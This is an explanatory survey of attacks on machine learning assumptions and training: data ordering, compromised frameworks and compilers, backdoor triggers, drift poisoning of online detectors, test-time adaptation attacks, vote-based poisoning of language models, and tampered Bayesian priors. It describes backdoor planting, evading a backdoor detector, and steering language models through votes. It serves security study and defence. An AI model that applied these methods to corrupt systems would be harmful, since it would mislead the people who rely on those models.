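# Attacks on a Machine Learning System's Assumptions and Training Methods

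## What does a learning system rely on besides its data?

In machine learning, developers supply examples and a fitting procedure, and the procedure produces the program. For a spam filter, the procedure adjusts numbers until they separate the spam in the developers' collection from the ordinary mail, without anyone writing a rule about lottery winnings. The finished program is called a model, and the numbers are its weights. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in a field called adversarial machine learning have studied how people attack such systems and how to defend them.

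Much of the work on attacking machine learning systems concerns data, as in data poisoning, where an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. But a model also depends on its developers' assumptions about where the examples come from, the type of model they choose, how they score its mistakes, the random numbers training starts from, and software that other people wrote. An attacker can interfere with any of these, and the question is whether doing so affects the model more deeply than poisoned data does.

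### From photographs to a classifier

Suppose a small team wants software that recognises road signs from a car. It needs a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop", "give way" and "speed limit 100". The team collects tens of thousands of photographs, and people label each one. The team trains the model on most of the photographs and keeps the rest as a test set to measure the finished model. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, insist that the test set be independent of the training data, since otherwise the score gives no reliable information about the model.

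Already the team takes something on trust. It cares about the photographs that cars will take next year, and it can measure errors only on those it has. What connects the two is the i.i.d. assumption (short for "independent and identically distributed"): every example is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Stationarity is the part of that assumption which says that the distribution does not change between training and use. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, spell out what stationarity buys. It reduces the problem of predicting well in future to a sum that the team can compute today:

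f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label and f is a candidate model. The formula selects the model in the set F with the smallest total loss on the training examples. If all the training and test photographs were taken in summer, the formula still has a solution, and that model may still score well on the test set, even though neither set includes snow-covered signs.

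The symbol ℓ is the loss, a function that scores each answer, usually zero for a correct one and positive for a wrong one. If the loss scores all mistakes alike, reading a stop sign as "speed limit 100" counts the same as confusing two speed limits, so training does nothing extra to prevent the more dangerous mistake. The set F is the model family. Barreno and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing it: a lookup table reproduces every training example but is useless on new ones, while a linear function generalizes to new examples but may be too simple for a complex problem. Our team chooses a neural network and sets its architecture, meaning the number and type of its layers and how they connect.

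A neural network usually has so many weights that many settings of them fit the training data equally well, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models with equivalent scores on held-out data. Whatever makes the pipeline return one of these models rather than another is its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the weights' values before training (the initialisation) and the details of the fitting procedure.

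D'Amour and colleagues tested production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They repeated training while changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed (the number from which a computer generates all the "random" numbers in a run). The resulting models scored alike on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. A mismatch between the data and the world would not explain this divergence by itself, because it would have hurt all the models in much the same way. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the point to medical imaging and raises the question of what a significant difference between two models can prove if two seeds of the same model can also differ significantly. None of this research involved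 an attacker, but it suggests why one might take an interest in seeds, since the seed can influence behaviour that the test score does not measure.

### The update rule

The team now has to find good weights. Almost everyone does this with some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a long series of small corrections, each computed on a small batch of examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the basic rule, which amounts to

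θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L̂ₖ(θₖ)

where θₖ is the list of all weights at step k, L̂ₖ is the average loss on the examples in batch k, and ∇L̂ₖ is its gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise that loss fastest. The minus sign sends the weights the other way. The learning rate η fixes how far they move. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run may take a hundred of them.

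Training on the same examples in a different order can produce different weights. For example, a model with one weight w, starting at 0, predicts w·x and is trained on squared error with η = 0.1. The first example has x = 1 and y = 2, so the gradient is 2(0 − 2) = −4 and w moves to 0.4. The second has x = 1 and y = 0, so the gradient is 2(0.4 − 0) = 0.8 and w falls to 0.32. In the opposite order, the first step would leave w at 0 and the second would move it to 0.4.

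Differences between batches are normally supposed to average out. If every batch is equally likely to come next, the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the whole training set. A single batch's gradient can be very far from that average, so the guarantee depends on random sampling. Shumailov and colleagues observe that "in practice this randomness is rarely tested or enforced".

The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that the team chooses before training. Others include the optimiser (the variant of SGD) and the dropout rate, the share of the network that training switches off at random at each step. Teams mostly find good values by trying several and comparing the results on validation data, another portion of the collection held back for this purpose. An attacker could corrupt this data too. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat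 Modeling for AI*, list hyperparameters among eight kinds of asset that developers should protect, and note that an attacker who manipulates validation results can influence the choice of hyperparameters.

### Software that other people wrote

Most teams use a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow instead of programming the update rule themselves. Berghoff and colleagues warn that these frameworks may contain bugs or backdoors. In late December 2022, for example, someone got a malicious dependency into PyTorch's nightly builds. Many teams also start from a network that another organisation has trained, and inherit whatever that organisation put into its weights.

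When training ends, a compiler translates the model into machine code for the car's computer. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that people who trust a program's source code are also trusting the compiler. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the same is true of neural networks, because developers can seldom prove that a compiled model still computes what they designed. The paper lists 24 places in the pipeline where an attacker could insert a backdoor. Five involve collecting, cleaning, splitting and preprocessing data. The others include batch sampling, the architecture, initial weights, hyperparameters, the training run, several stages of compilation, the hardware and the operating system. The list leaves out the compilers that developers use during training.

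### Backdoors, triggers and access

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the attacker. The input, or the feature of an input, that activates it is the trigger. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate this with road signs. An attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticky note to the training set, labelled "speed limit 100". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs and speed limit signs correctly but misreads a stop sign with a yellow note. The test set contains no yellow notes, so the model's score looks normal. The model's weights now contain a function, the trigger rule, that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. In this case the rule is crude, roughly "yellow square on a red sign", but other attackers can make it much less obvious.

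Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such an attack requires influence over the training data and later over the inputs, since somebody must put the note on the sign.

What people can do to a finished model, or learn about it, depends on their access to it. With black-box access they can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while white-box access also lets them read the weights and architecture. NIST applies these terms to attackers and defines white-box more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data and hyperparameters as well. It calls the range of cases in between "gray-box." The same distinction applies to inspectors checking whether a model is safe to use.

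### The taxonomy of 2006

Barreno and colleagues published the first widely used classification of attacks on machine learning systems. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and classifies each event as normal or as an intrusion. They first sort attacks by influence. Causative attacks change what the system learns, while exploratory attacks only gather information, by probing the system or analysing it offline. They also sort attacks by the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the system becomes useless.

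| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Mistrain the detector so that an intrusion passes as normal | Mistrain it so that it rejects legitimate connections, until administrators switch it off |
| Exploratory | Probe for an intrusion that the detector already lets through | Find inputs that the detector gets wrong |

Attacks also range from targeted ones, which aim to cause errors on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate ones, which aim to cause any error of the desired type. The yellow note attack is a fairly targeted causative integrity attack.

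The scheme has lasted well, but its attackers can influence training only through data. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined causative attacks as altering training "through influence over the training data". They assume, as is standard in security, that everyone knows the learning algorithm, but nobody in their scheme changes it. Even in their mathematical model of an attacker's effort, where the attacker knows the detector's exact state and supplies every data point, the detector keeps retraining by its designers' rule.

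In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, including control of training data and, separately, control of source code, such as the random number generator and third-party libraries. They note that an attacker can plant a backdoor through source code, particularly when a developer outsources training to a more powerful company.

### Two kinds of attacker

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dataset-level attackers, who can change the training data but not how training runs. An example is someone who uploads mislabelled photographs to a public collection from which the road-sign team later downloads. That person cannot control anything that happens after the download.

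A training-level attacker can change the code, settings, data order, random numbers or weights used in training. Jia and colleagues consider a cloud provider that receives a client's dataset, training procedure, architecture and hyperparameters, and returns a trained model. The client never sees what data the servers used, so a dishonest provider can add as many poisoned examples as it likes. It can also alter the training procedure. In one of their experiments, lowering the learning rate on the poisoned examples was enough to evade Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches a finished model for suspiciously small triggers.

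This provider can do everything a dataset-level attacker can and more, so it would not be surprising if it did more damage. Cases where the attacker leaves the data alone are more informative. Shumailov and colleagues study an attacker who does not add or edit examples and only decides which ones the model sees next. The attacker's code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the sampling software.

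Many people can tamper with training without breaking in, including the cloud provider a client hires and the maintainers of the software libraries used in training. Ordinary computer security should deal with intruders, but it may not stop people who already have legitimate access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues remark that developers increasingly have little or no view of large parts of the infrastructure on which they train.

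Two cases fit the division badly. A malicious compiler that acts after training changes neither the data nor the training run, but it belongs here with the training-level attacks because it also corrupts the process that turns data into a working model. The second case arises because an attacker's point of access doesn't determine the target. A dataset-level attacker can target an assumption, for instance by supplying accurate examples that don't represent the inputs the model will receive.

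### What "deeper" could mean

Three tests can replace the vague word "deeper", and an attack may pass one and fail another. The following sections present the evidence on each test.

Even if an auditor checks every photograph and label and finds nothing false, the harm may still be possible, depending on what else the audit covers. A collection of correctly labelled signs, all photographed in July, would pass a check of the labels but might not be representative. An audit of the stored files also does not establish in what order, or how often, the examples reached the model.

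Whether an attack escapes inspection of the finished model depends a good deal on the inspector's access, because a backdoor that nobody finds by submitting inputs may still be visible in the weights. Claims that a backdoor escapes inspection also vary in strength. Some researchers report that today's detectors missed a backdoor, while others make the much stronger claim to have proved that no inspector with realistic computing power could find it.

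The road-sign team could try to reduce the harm with more clean data. It could collect more photographs before training, so that bad ones make up a smaller share, or keep training the finished model on new clean examples in the hope that the unwanted behaviour fades. An attack might survive one of these remedies but not the other. For poisoning, the effect of collecting more data depends largely on whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of examples. If the attacker needs a fixed share, doubling the collection means they must poison twice as many examples, but if they need a fixed number, the extra photographs don't make the attack any harder.

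## What happens when an attacker breaks what the learner assumes about its data?

If the road-sign team trains only on July photographs, its model will do worse in winter even if no one attacks it. An attacker can create a mismatch like this on purpose, while the training procedure runs as its designers intended. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which shares its title with the NIST taxonomy, that sophisticated adversaries often try to break the assumptions practitioners make about data, including stationarity and independence. Independence fails, for example, when someone chooses an input based on how the system treated earlier ones.

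### A detector that follows its data

Network operators know that their data are not stationary, because traffic changes with the time of day and the applications in use. Many therefore use online learning, in which the model keeps updating as data arrive. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that online learning weakens the stationarity assumption to allow for long-term change. They also warned that it gives an adversary a chance to shape that change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

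For example, a simple detector starts with 100 measurements of normal traffic, each a point in space, and computes their mean. It raises an alarm if a new point lies farther than R from the mean. Otherwise it accepts the point as normal, adds it to its data and recomputes the mean. The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside this boundary.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, assume that this attacker always knows where the centre is and can read and add to the traffic, but cannot alter what others have sent. The attacker's best move is then to submit a point just inside the boundary, on the line from the centre to the intrusion. The detector accepts the point, which shifts the centre and the boundary a little, and the attacker places the next point just inside the new boundary.

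How far each point moves the centre depends on which past data still count. Suppose that every accepted point counts equally for ever. At the k-th attack point the detector averages over 100 + k points, so the centre moves by R/(100 + k). The first point moves it by R/101, the hundredth by R/200 and the thousandth by R/1,100. After i points the total movement, in radii, is

D = 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i)

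which grows only about as fast as ln(1 + i/100). Now suppose instead that each new point always has weight 1/100, so that old data gradually fade. Every attack point then moves the centre by R/100, however many came before it.

| Distance the centre must move | Points needed if all past data count | Points needed if each new point has weight 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 173 | 100 |
| 2 radii | 643 | 200 |
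| 3 radii | 1,919 | 300 |

The attacker does the same thing in both cases, but the effort required differs because the designers made different assumptions about how long past data stay valid. Designers cannot simply choose the assumption that makes the attack hardest. Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector that keeps all past data loses the ability to adjust to legitimate change, which was the reason for updating it at all. If honest traffic moved by three radii, this detector would follow it just as slowly as it follows the attacker.

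### What the early analyses found

Barreno and colleagues had derived a version of the left-hand result in their 2006 paper. For a detector that starts with N points and retrains only on points it has itself classified as normal, they gave a lower bound on the number of attack points:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With N = 100, the formula gives 172 points for moving the centre one radius and 1,909 for three, just under the exact counts. An attacker needs fewer points if they are spread over more rounds of training. If the detector has no initial data and the attacker supplies every point, moving the centre three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds, or 10 over ten rounds. Sending every point in the first round shifts the centre only a limited distance, and the points already placed make it harder to move in later rounds.

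Kloft and Laskov showed in 2010 that the exponential growth in the number of attack points needed depends heavily on the detector's unlimited memory. For a detector that keeps a fixed number n of points, they proved that the centre moves i/n radii after i attack points, which gives the right-hand column. The proof covers detectors that discard a random old point, where the result holds on average, and detectors that replace their current mean. They argue that discarding the oldest point is no safer. Discarding the point nearest to the new one preserves variety, but in their simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, and when the data had many dimensions it moved faster than under the simpler rules.

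They then dropped the assumption that the attacker controls all the traffic. Let ν be the attacker's share. An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, while an honest point, on average, pulls it back by 1/n of the distance it has already moved. The two effects balance when the centre has moved

D = ν/(1 − ν)

radii, and on average it never gets farther. An attacker with a tenth of the traffic gains a ninth of a radius, however long the attack lasts, and one who wants to move the centre a full radius needs half the traffic. This is a stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, which an attacker with enough time can always pay.

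The guarantee holds only while honest points keep pulling the centre back. If they all lie within R of the original centre and the centre moves more than two radii, they all fall outside the boundary. The detector then rejects them, so nothing pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a rule that returns the detector to a safe earlier state and stops updates when false alarms exceed a set rate. With that limit at 0.5%, the cap on how far an attacker with a tenth of the traffic can move the centre rises only from about 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

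Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 web requests recorded at a Fraunhofer institute and on 20 classes of attack generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. The intrusions lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the boundary. An attacker with full control had to overwrite at most 35% of the 250 training points. The formula predicted that an attacker with partial control would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the intrusion. They simulated one intrusion in this setting, for which the predicted share was 15.2%, and the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 15% of the traffic would be hard on a popular site. However, a small business server may receive so little traffic that an attacker could do so easily.

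Huang and colleagues describe a slow attack on a less artificial detector, which learns the main patterns of variation in traffic across a backbone network and flags large departures from them. The attacker planned to flood one route, and in the weeks before the flood added junk traffic to that route so that the detector would learn to treat big swings there as normal. The attacker increased the junk by a fixed factor each week, a method called boiling frog poisoning. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

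As a partial defence, the 2006 paper suggests keeping a separate test set of known intrusions and checking the detector against it after each retraining. This would catch a centre that had drifted towards one of them, but the set would not include intrusions the defenders had never seen.

These older results concern detectors simple enough to analyse exactly. Only the sphere's centre moves, and each point moves it by a known amount. A neural network's weights respond much less predictably to a new example, so the formulas do not carry over, but the question of which past data should count still applies.

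### One mistake, submitted many times

The operators could avoid all this by freezing the model once training ends, but it would still be open to attacks on independence. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on inputs designed to fool models, Goodfellow (2018) distinguished two ways an attacker can violate the i.i.d. assumption. The attacker can use inputs from a different distribution than the training data, such as an altered stop sign when the model was trained on ordinary photographs. The attacker may also violate independence by finding a single input that the model gets wrong, perhaps an ordinary one, and sending it every time.

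Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates how breaking the assumption of independent inputs affects a classifier with 2% error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may submit 10,000 inputs, the size of the usual test set. With an error rate r, finding a mistake takes 1/r attempts on average, which is 50 here. The attacker then repeats the mistake for the remaining 9,950 inputs, raising the error rate to 99.51%. The model and its training data have not changed. The 2% was an accurate average over independently drawn inputs, but the attacker's repeated inputs are not independent.

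Making the model more accurate only makes the attacker search longer. Goodfellow calculates that to keep the model's error rate under this attack to 5% over 10,000 inputs, the developers would need a natural error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, and even that would not be enough in a longer deployment. Adding fixed randomness to the answers doesn't stop the attack either. If the attacker finds an input for which the correct answer isn't the model's most likely one, repeating it still produces errors more than half the time. The attack is weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. With ten classes, the search takes very roughly ten times as long, and in speech recognition, where the possible outputs are whole sentences, the attack is no longer very effective.

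It also matters whether an attacker can keep trying with little effort or risk. Goodfellow contrasts two cases. If a guard photographs visitors at a gate, someone who keeps returning in different patterned glasses may well be arrested. But anyone can test a detector of fake images from anonymous accounts, and a propagandist needs only one fake that passes, so a detector with 99% accuracy may be of little use.

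As an example of a defence, Goodfellow describes a model that remembers its inputs and refuses to classify any it has seen before. This stops simple repetition, but an attacker with a private copy of the model can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. Honest users also repeat inputs, for example when two people receive the same email and both check whether it is spam. Goodfellow concludes that a fixed model will always be vulnerable and that defenders need models that keep changing after deployment. He offers this as a direction for research, and concedes that training updates often ruin a model and that nobody can yet verify in advance that an algorithm's updates will stay reliable.

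The remedy for one broken assumption is to keep updating the model, but this can cause problems when strangers supply the data, as the drifting detector shows. Goodfellow's memory defence avoids this because it changes only which inputs the model refuses, whereas most systems that adapt in practice change their weights or their training data.

### Systems that adapt after deployment

One recent form of this is test-time adaptation. A model trained on clear photographs may receive blurred or noisy ones in use, so the operator lets it adjust to each incoming batch, without labels, before it makes predictions. Some methods recompute the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values. Others change the weights so that the model's predictions become more confident. In a shared service, one batch may contain inputs from many users, so each user's inputs affect the predictions the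 others receive.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous these attacks are. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which a few malicious inputs in a batch substantially reduced accuracy. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such studies assumed too powerful an attacker, for example one with access to other users' inputs. When they benchmarked existing attacks under more realistic conditions, the adaptive methods were more robust than people had believed.

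Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) placed similar restrictions on the attacker in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*. The attacker has the original model, for instance because its developers published it, but doesn't know how the service adapts it and cannot see or alter what other users submit. The attacker can only send slightly altered images of their own. Earlier attacks on these systems pushed a whole class towards a wrong answer, such as labelling every stop sign "go", and an operator might notice that answer suddenly becoming more common. Nguyen and Nguyen wanted only images carrying a trigger, such as a patch on an object, to receive the wrong answer.

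The attacker prepares the attack by simulating it on their own copy of the model. In each round, they randomly divide their images into three groups. They add the trigger to some images, which stand in for the victims, leave others unchanged as bystanders, and make small changes to the rest. They then adjust these small changes so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer for the victims while its answers for the bystanders stay the same, which keeps the attack hidden. The two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, so the method prioritises the chosen answer and treats secrecy as a constraint.

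On standard image datasets with added corruption, about 90% of the targeted images received the attacker's chosen answer, while the overall distribution of answers stayed close to normal. The attack resembles a backdoor, although nobody tampered with training and the published model is clean. It works only if the attacker's images land in the same batch as the victim's.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system closer to the detectors of 2006. A classifier decides whether a program is malware, and a second model ranks new programs by how much they differ from the training data. Human analysts inspect the highest-ranked programs, 500 in most of the experiments, and the operator adds the most unusual of these to the training set for the next version. The analysts label every program correctly, so the attacker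 has to work with harmless programs. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to harmless files, hoping the retrained classifier will treat the pattern as a sign that a program is harmless, and later adds the same pattern to malware.

The design requires the attacker to make the harmless files look unusual enough that the operator selects them for retraining, while keeping the malware from looking so unusual that it reaches an analyst. The attacker also knows only a tenth of the original training data and cannot freely edit a working program. In one of the two datasets, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 measured features without breaking the file. Yang and colleagues report that some attacks that fool the classifier work poorly against the drift detector, which suggests that the detector offers some protection even though nobody designed it for security.

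Attackers can also corrupt language models that learn from user ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has only an ordinary user account. Because a language model's answers vary at random, the attacker can prompt it until it produces a desired statement, then vote for that answer and against the others. After training on these votes, the model repeated invented facts to all users, favoured insecure code in some tests and reproduced false financial news. The developers had treated votes as evidence of what users like, but here one person had chosen both the answers and the votes.

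Adaptation can also work against an attacker. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models trained once, and lists the slow accumulation of poisoned data as a subject for future attacks. One reason for the resistance may be the effect seen in the fixed-weight detector, where later honest data pull the centre back as long as the detector still accepts them. A system may also get worse by learning from its own output. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of adaptive intrusion detection, cites a malware detector that deteriorated as it retrained on its own unchecked labels.

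### Is this anything more than data poisoning?

All these attackers send data. The detector's attacker sends points, Hillel's attacker sends votes, and the attacker who repeats a mistake sends one ordinary image. None of them can change how training runs, so their access gives them at most the powers of a dataset-level attacker.

These attacks are distinctive because the individual data items may have nothing wrong with them. Each of the 300 points that moved the fixed-weight detector by three radii was within the boundary when it arrived, and none has a false label, because the detector uses no labels. The sequence reveals the attack, because 300 points in a row fall on the same side of the centre. An auditor who shuffled the file before reading it would lose that evidence. In the CIFAR-10 case, there is no suspicious training file to read.

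The number of malicious points an attacker needs also depends as much on the detector's assumption about its data as on the amount of clean data. If the detector counts all past points, starting with ten times as many means the attacker needs about ten times as many malicious points. If each new point has a fixed weight of 1/100, the extra history doesn't help the defense, and only honest traffic that arrives during the attack does. The operators could give new points less weight, but the detector would then adapt more slowly to real changes.

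These attacks are harder to hide from someone who can inspect the model, because they can compare the detector's centre with last month's and see that it has moved. The comparison won't show whether the traffic changed by itself or somebody moved the centre deliberately. To find out, the operators would need to know who sent the points.

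## What happens when an attacker changes the learner's prior or settings?

The attackers who moved the detector's centre had to send it traffic. Someone who can edit the learning software can instead leave the training examples unchanged and alter the assumptions the software starts with. Bayesian statistics expresses these assumptions as a probability distribution, called the prior, so the effect of tampering with them can be calculated. A neural network's inductive bias plays a similar role, but it isn't written down as a distribution.

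### The prior and Bayes' rule

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands on heads while the rest are fair. Somebody draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. Before the flips, the probability of having drawn the odd coin was 1/102, which is the prior. The odd coin always produces ten heads, and a fair coin does so once in 1,024 attempts. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the data under it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior:

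P(odd coin | ten heads) = 1 / (1 + 101/1,024) ≈ 0.91

If an attacker edits the software so that it assumes a million coins, the same ten heads give a posterior of only 0.001. After thirty heads the posterior is above 0.999 again. But if the attacker sets the prior probability of the odd coin to zero, the posterior stays at zero after any number of heads, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior.

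The same applies to an unknown proportion. Suppose the road-sign team wants to know how often its camera takes a usable picture at night, and 8 of 10 trials succeed. A common prior for a proportion is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + s, b + f), so the parameters work like counts of earlier successes and failures. Beta(1, 1) treats every proportion between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the team's trials turn it into Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75. If an attacker replaces the prior with Beta(2, 38), whose mean is 0.05, the same trials produce Beta(10, 40), with mean 0.20.

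| | Estimate after 8 successes in 10 | Estimate after 800 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Beta(2, 38) prior | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Beta(1, 1) prior, 33 false failures added to the data | 0.20 | 0.77 |

As the last row shows, the attacker could have done the same damage by poisoning the data. The two attacks are equivalent in this model because Beta(2, 38) is exactly what Beta(1, 1) becomes after one success and 37 failures. An auditor of the data would find 33 false records in a file of 43 after the poisoning, but none after the attack on the prior, which changes only two numbers in the software.

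The tampering hardly matters after 1,000 honest trials, but that depends on how strong a prior the attacker chose. Beta(2,000, 38,000) also has a mean of 5%, but it counts for as much as 40,000 trials, so 800 successes in 1,000 raise the estimate only to 0.07. A poisoner would have to add about 10,700 false failures to get the same result, whereas an attacker who can edit the prior can set this one as easily as a weaker one. A prior that excludes the true rate does more damage, because no amount of data can correct it. If the attacker spreads the probability evenly between 0 and 0.5, with none above, the estimate after 800 successes in 1,000 is just under 0.5, and a million more trials would not push it above 0.5.

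Anyone who looks at the prior can easily find this kind of tampering. Even someone who sees only the posterior, Beta(10, 40), can work out that it contains 50 trials' worth of evidence when the team ran ten. The statistician Michael Evans, in his *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, recommends another check, which is to test for conflict between prior and data, meaning that the truth lies far out in the prior's tails. Under Beta(2, 38), the chance of eight or more successes in ten trials is less than one in a million, so the team would have good reason to be suspicious.

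For a single proportion, data eventually correct any prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every value, a condition known as Cromwell's rule. This condition is not enough when there are infinitely many unknowns. Sullivan (2015), in *Bayesian Brittleness*, cites David Freedman's 1960s example, in which each observation is the number of failures before a first success and the true chance of success is 1/4. Freedman's prior excludes no distribution over these counts, yet the posterior converges to a chance of 3/4 as the data accumulate.

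### Very small changes

Replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(2, 38) is a large change. Owhadi and colleagues asked how much effect a tiny change can have, which requires a way to measure its size. They mostly used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the distance is 0.01, the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most one percentage point. They also used the Prokhorov distance, which is more lenient because it counts slightly shifted outcomes as nearly the same.

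A Bayesian model consists of a family of candidate distributions and a prior over them. Owhadi and colleagues ask how far the posterior estimate of a quantity can move if each candidate changes by less than some distance α. Their first theorem covers models that do not concentrate probability on single points, which includes most models used for continuous measurements. However small α is, if the measurements are precise enough, some permitted change brings the estimate arbitrarily close to the highest value the original prior allowed, and another does the same for the lowest. The required precision does not depend on the number of observations. Two people could therefore use almost identical models on the same large dataset and reach opposite conclusions.

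A very small change to a learner's model can greatly change its estimate. In one example, the learner estimates the unknown mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. Its candidate distributions are indexed by θ, which is also between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. Candidates with θ near 0 put most of their probability near 0, and those with θ near 1 put most of it near 1. The only observation is 0.5, so by symmetry the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. An attacker then changes every candidate with θ below 0.999 by cutting its density to a billionth of its former value in a very narrow notch around 0.5. The total variation distance between the old and new candidates is tiny because the notch is so narrow, but the observation is now nearly impossible under almost all of them. The observation was never likely under the few candidates with θ above 0.999, but these now outweigh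 all the others by roughly a thousand to one, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Collecting more observations does not protect the estimate, because the probability of a dataset is a product over its observations and a notch around just one of them can rule a candidate out.

A second theorem concerns people who specify only some features of their prior, such as a distribution for the mean and the variance, and leave the rest open. If they fix finitely many features, the possible posterior estimates generally cover the whole range of the quantity. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), by Owhadi and Scovel, puts numbers on this. When k moments have a fixed distribution and the observation is known to within δ, the highest possible estimate of the mean is at least

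1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

With k = 1 and δ equal to a billionth, the formula gives 0.99, although the estimate before any data was 0.5. With k = 5 and the same precision, it gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Reaching 0.99 with k = 5 would require an observation accurate to about 34 decimal places.

### Is that the right way to measure a small change?

Critics object that whoever cuts the notch must already know where the observation will fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that sensitivity analysis, the standard way to test a prior, always looks for the worst prior given the data, so the objection would count against all sensitivity analysis. The objection matters more for a real attack. An attacker can put the notch in the right place by editing the software after the team has collected its data, but not by supplying a doctored library in advance.

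Another complaint is that such priors look absurd because they make the observed data improbable. Owhadi and colleagues answer with an example that rules out such candidates. They consider the probability that a quantity between 0 and 1 exceeds 3/4, when the prior expects its mean to be 3/8. Before any data, the highest possible value of this probability is 0.5. If the candidates must all give the data exactly the same probability, the highest value stays at 0.5, but nobody can learn anything from the data. If each candidate may differ from a reference distribution by a factor of 2, the highest value rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it is 0.99. When the limit applies to each observation separately, the highest value rises with more data. With a tolerance of 10% per observation, it is 0.87 after 10 observations and 0.9999 after 50.

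The most serious disagreement is over using total variation to measure changes to a model. In an online discussion, *Comments on “When Bayesian Inference Shatters”?*, one reader proposed comparing models by the largest ratio between the probabilities they give to any outcome. The notch is an enormous change by that measure because it divides the density by a billion. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves a related positive result. He measures a change to the candidates by how much it alters the logarithm of the probability of the observed data, on average over the prior, and shows that the posterior changes by at most a constant times that amount. In the notch example the logarithm falls by about 20.7 for 99.9% of the candidates, so the bound allows a large change in the posterior.

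In Sprungk's bound for changes to the prior, with total variation on both sides, the constant grows with the data, from about 7 after the camera's first 10 trials to about 63 after 1,000. The bound covers the worst possible change. As data narrow the range of plausible proportions, an attacker needs to alter only the small part of the prior within that range to affect the result. The change to Beta(2, 38) is smooth and does not target that part, so more data cancelled its effect in the table.

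Evans doubts that the theorems apply to real problems. Every instrument has finite accuracy, so he argues that continuous distributions are only approximations and that results which disappear when everything is finite should not carry much weight. For example, if the team records values to two decimals, a notch around one value removes about 0.01 of the probability from a fairly even density, so the probability removed cannot be made arbitrarily small. Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with coins, but expect problems with fine discretisations of continuous systems. Evans also thinks that a family of priors may be too large for its extremes to mean anything. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, disagreed, writing that these challenges "remain unanswered in my opinion".

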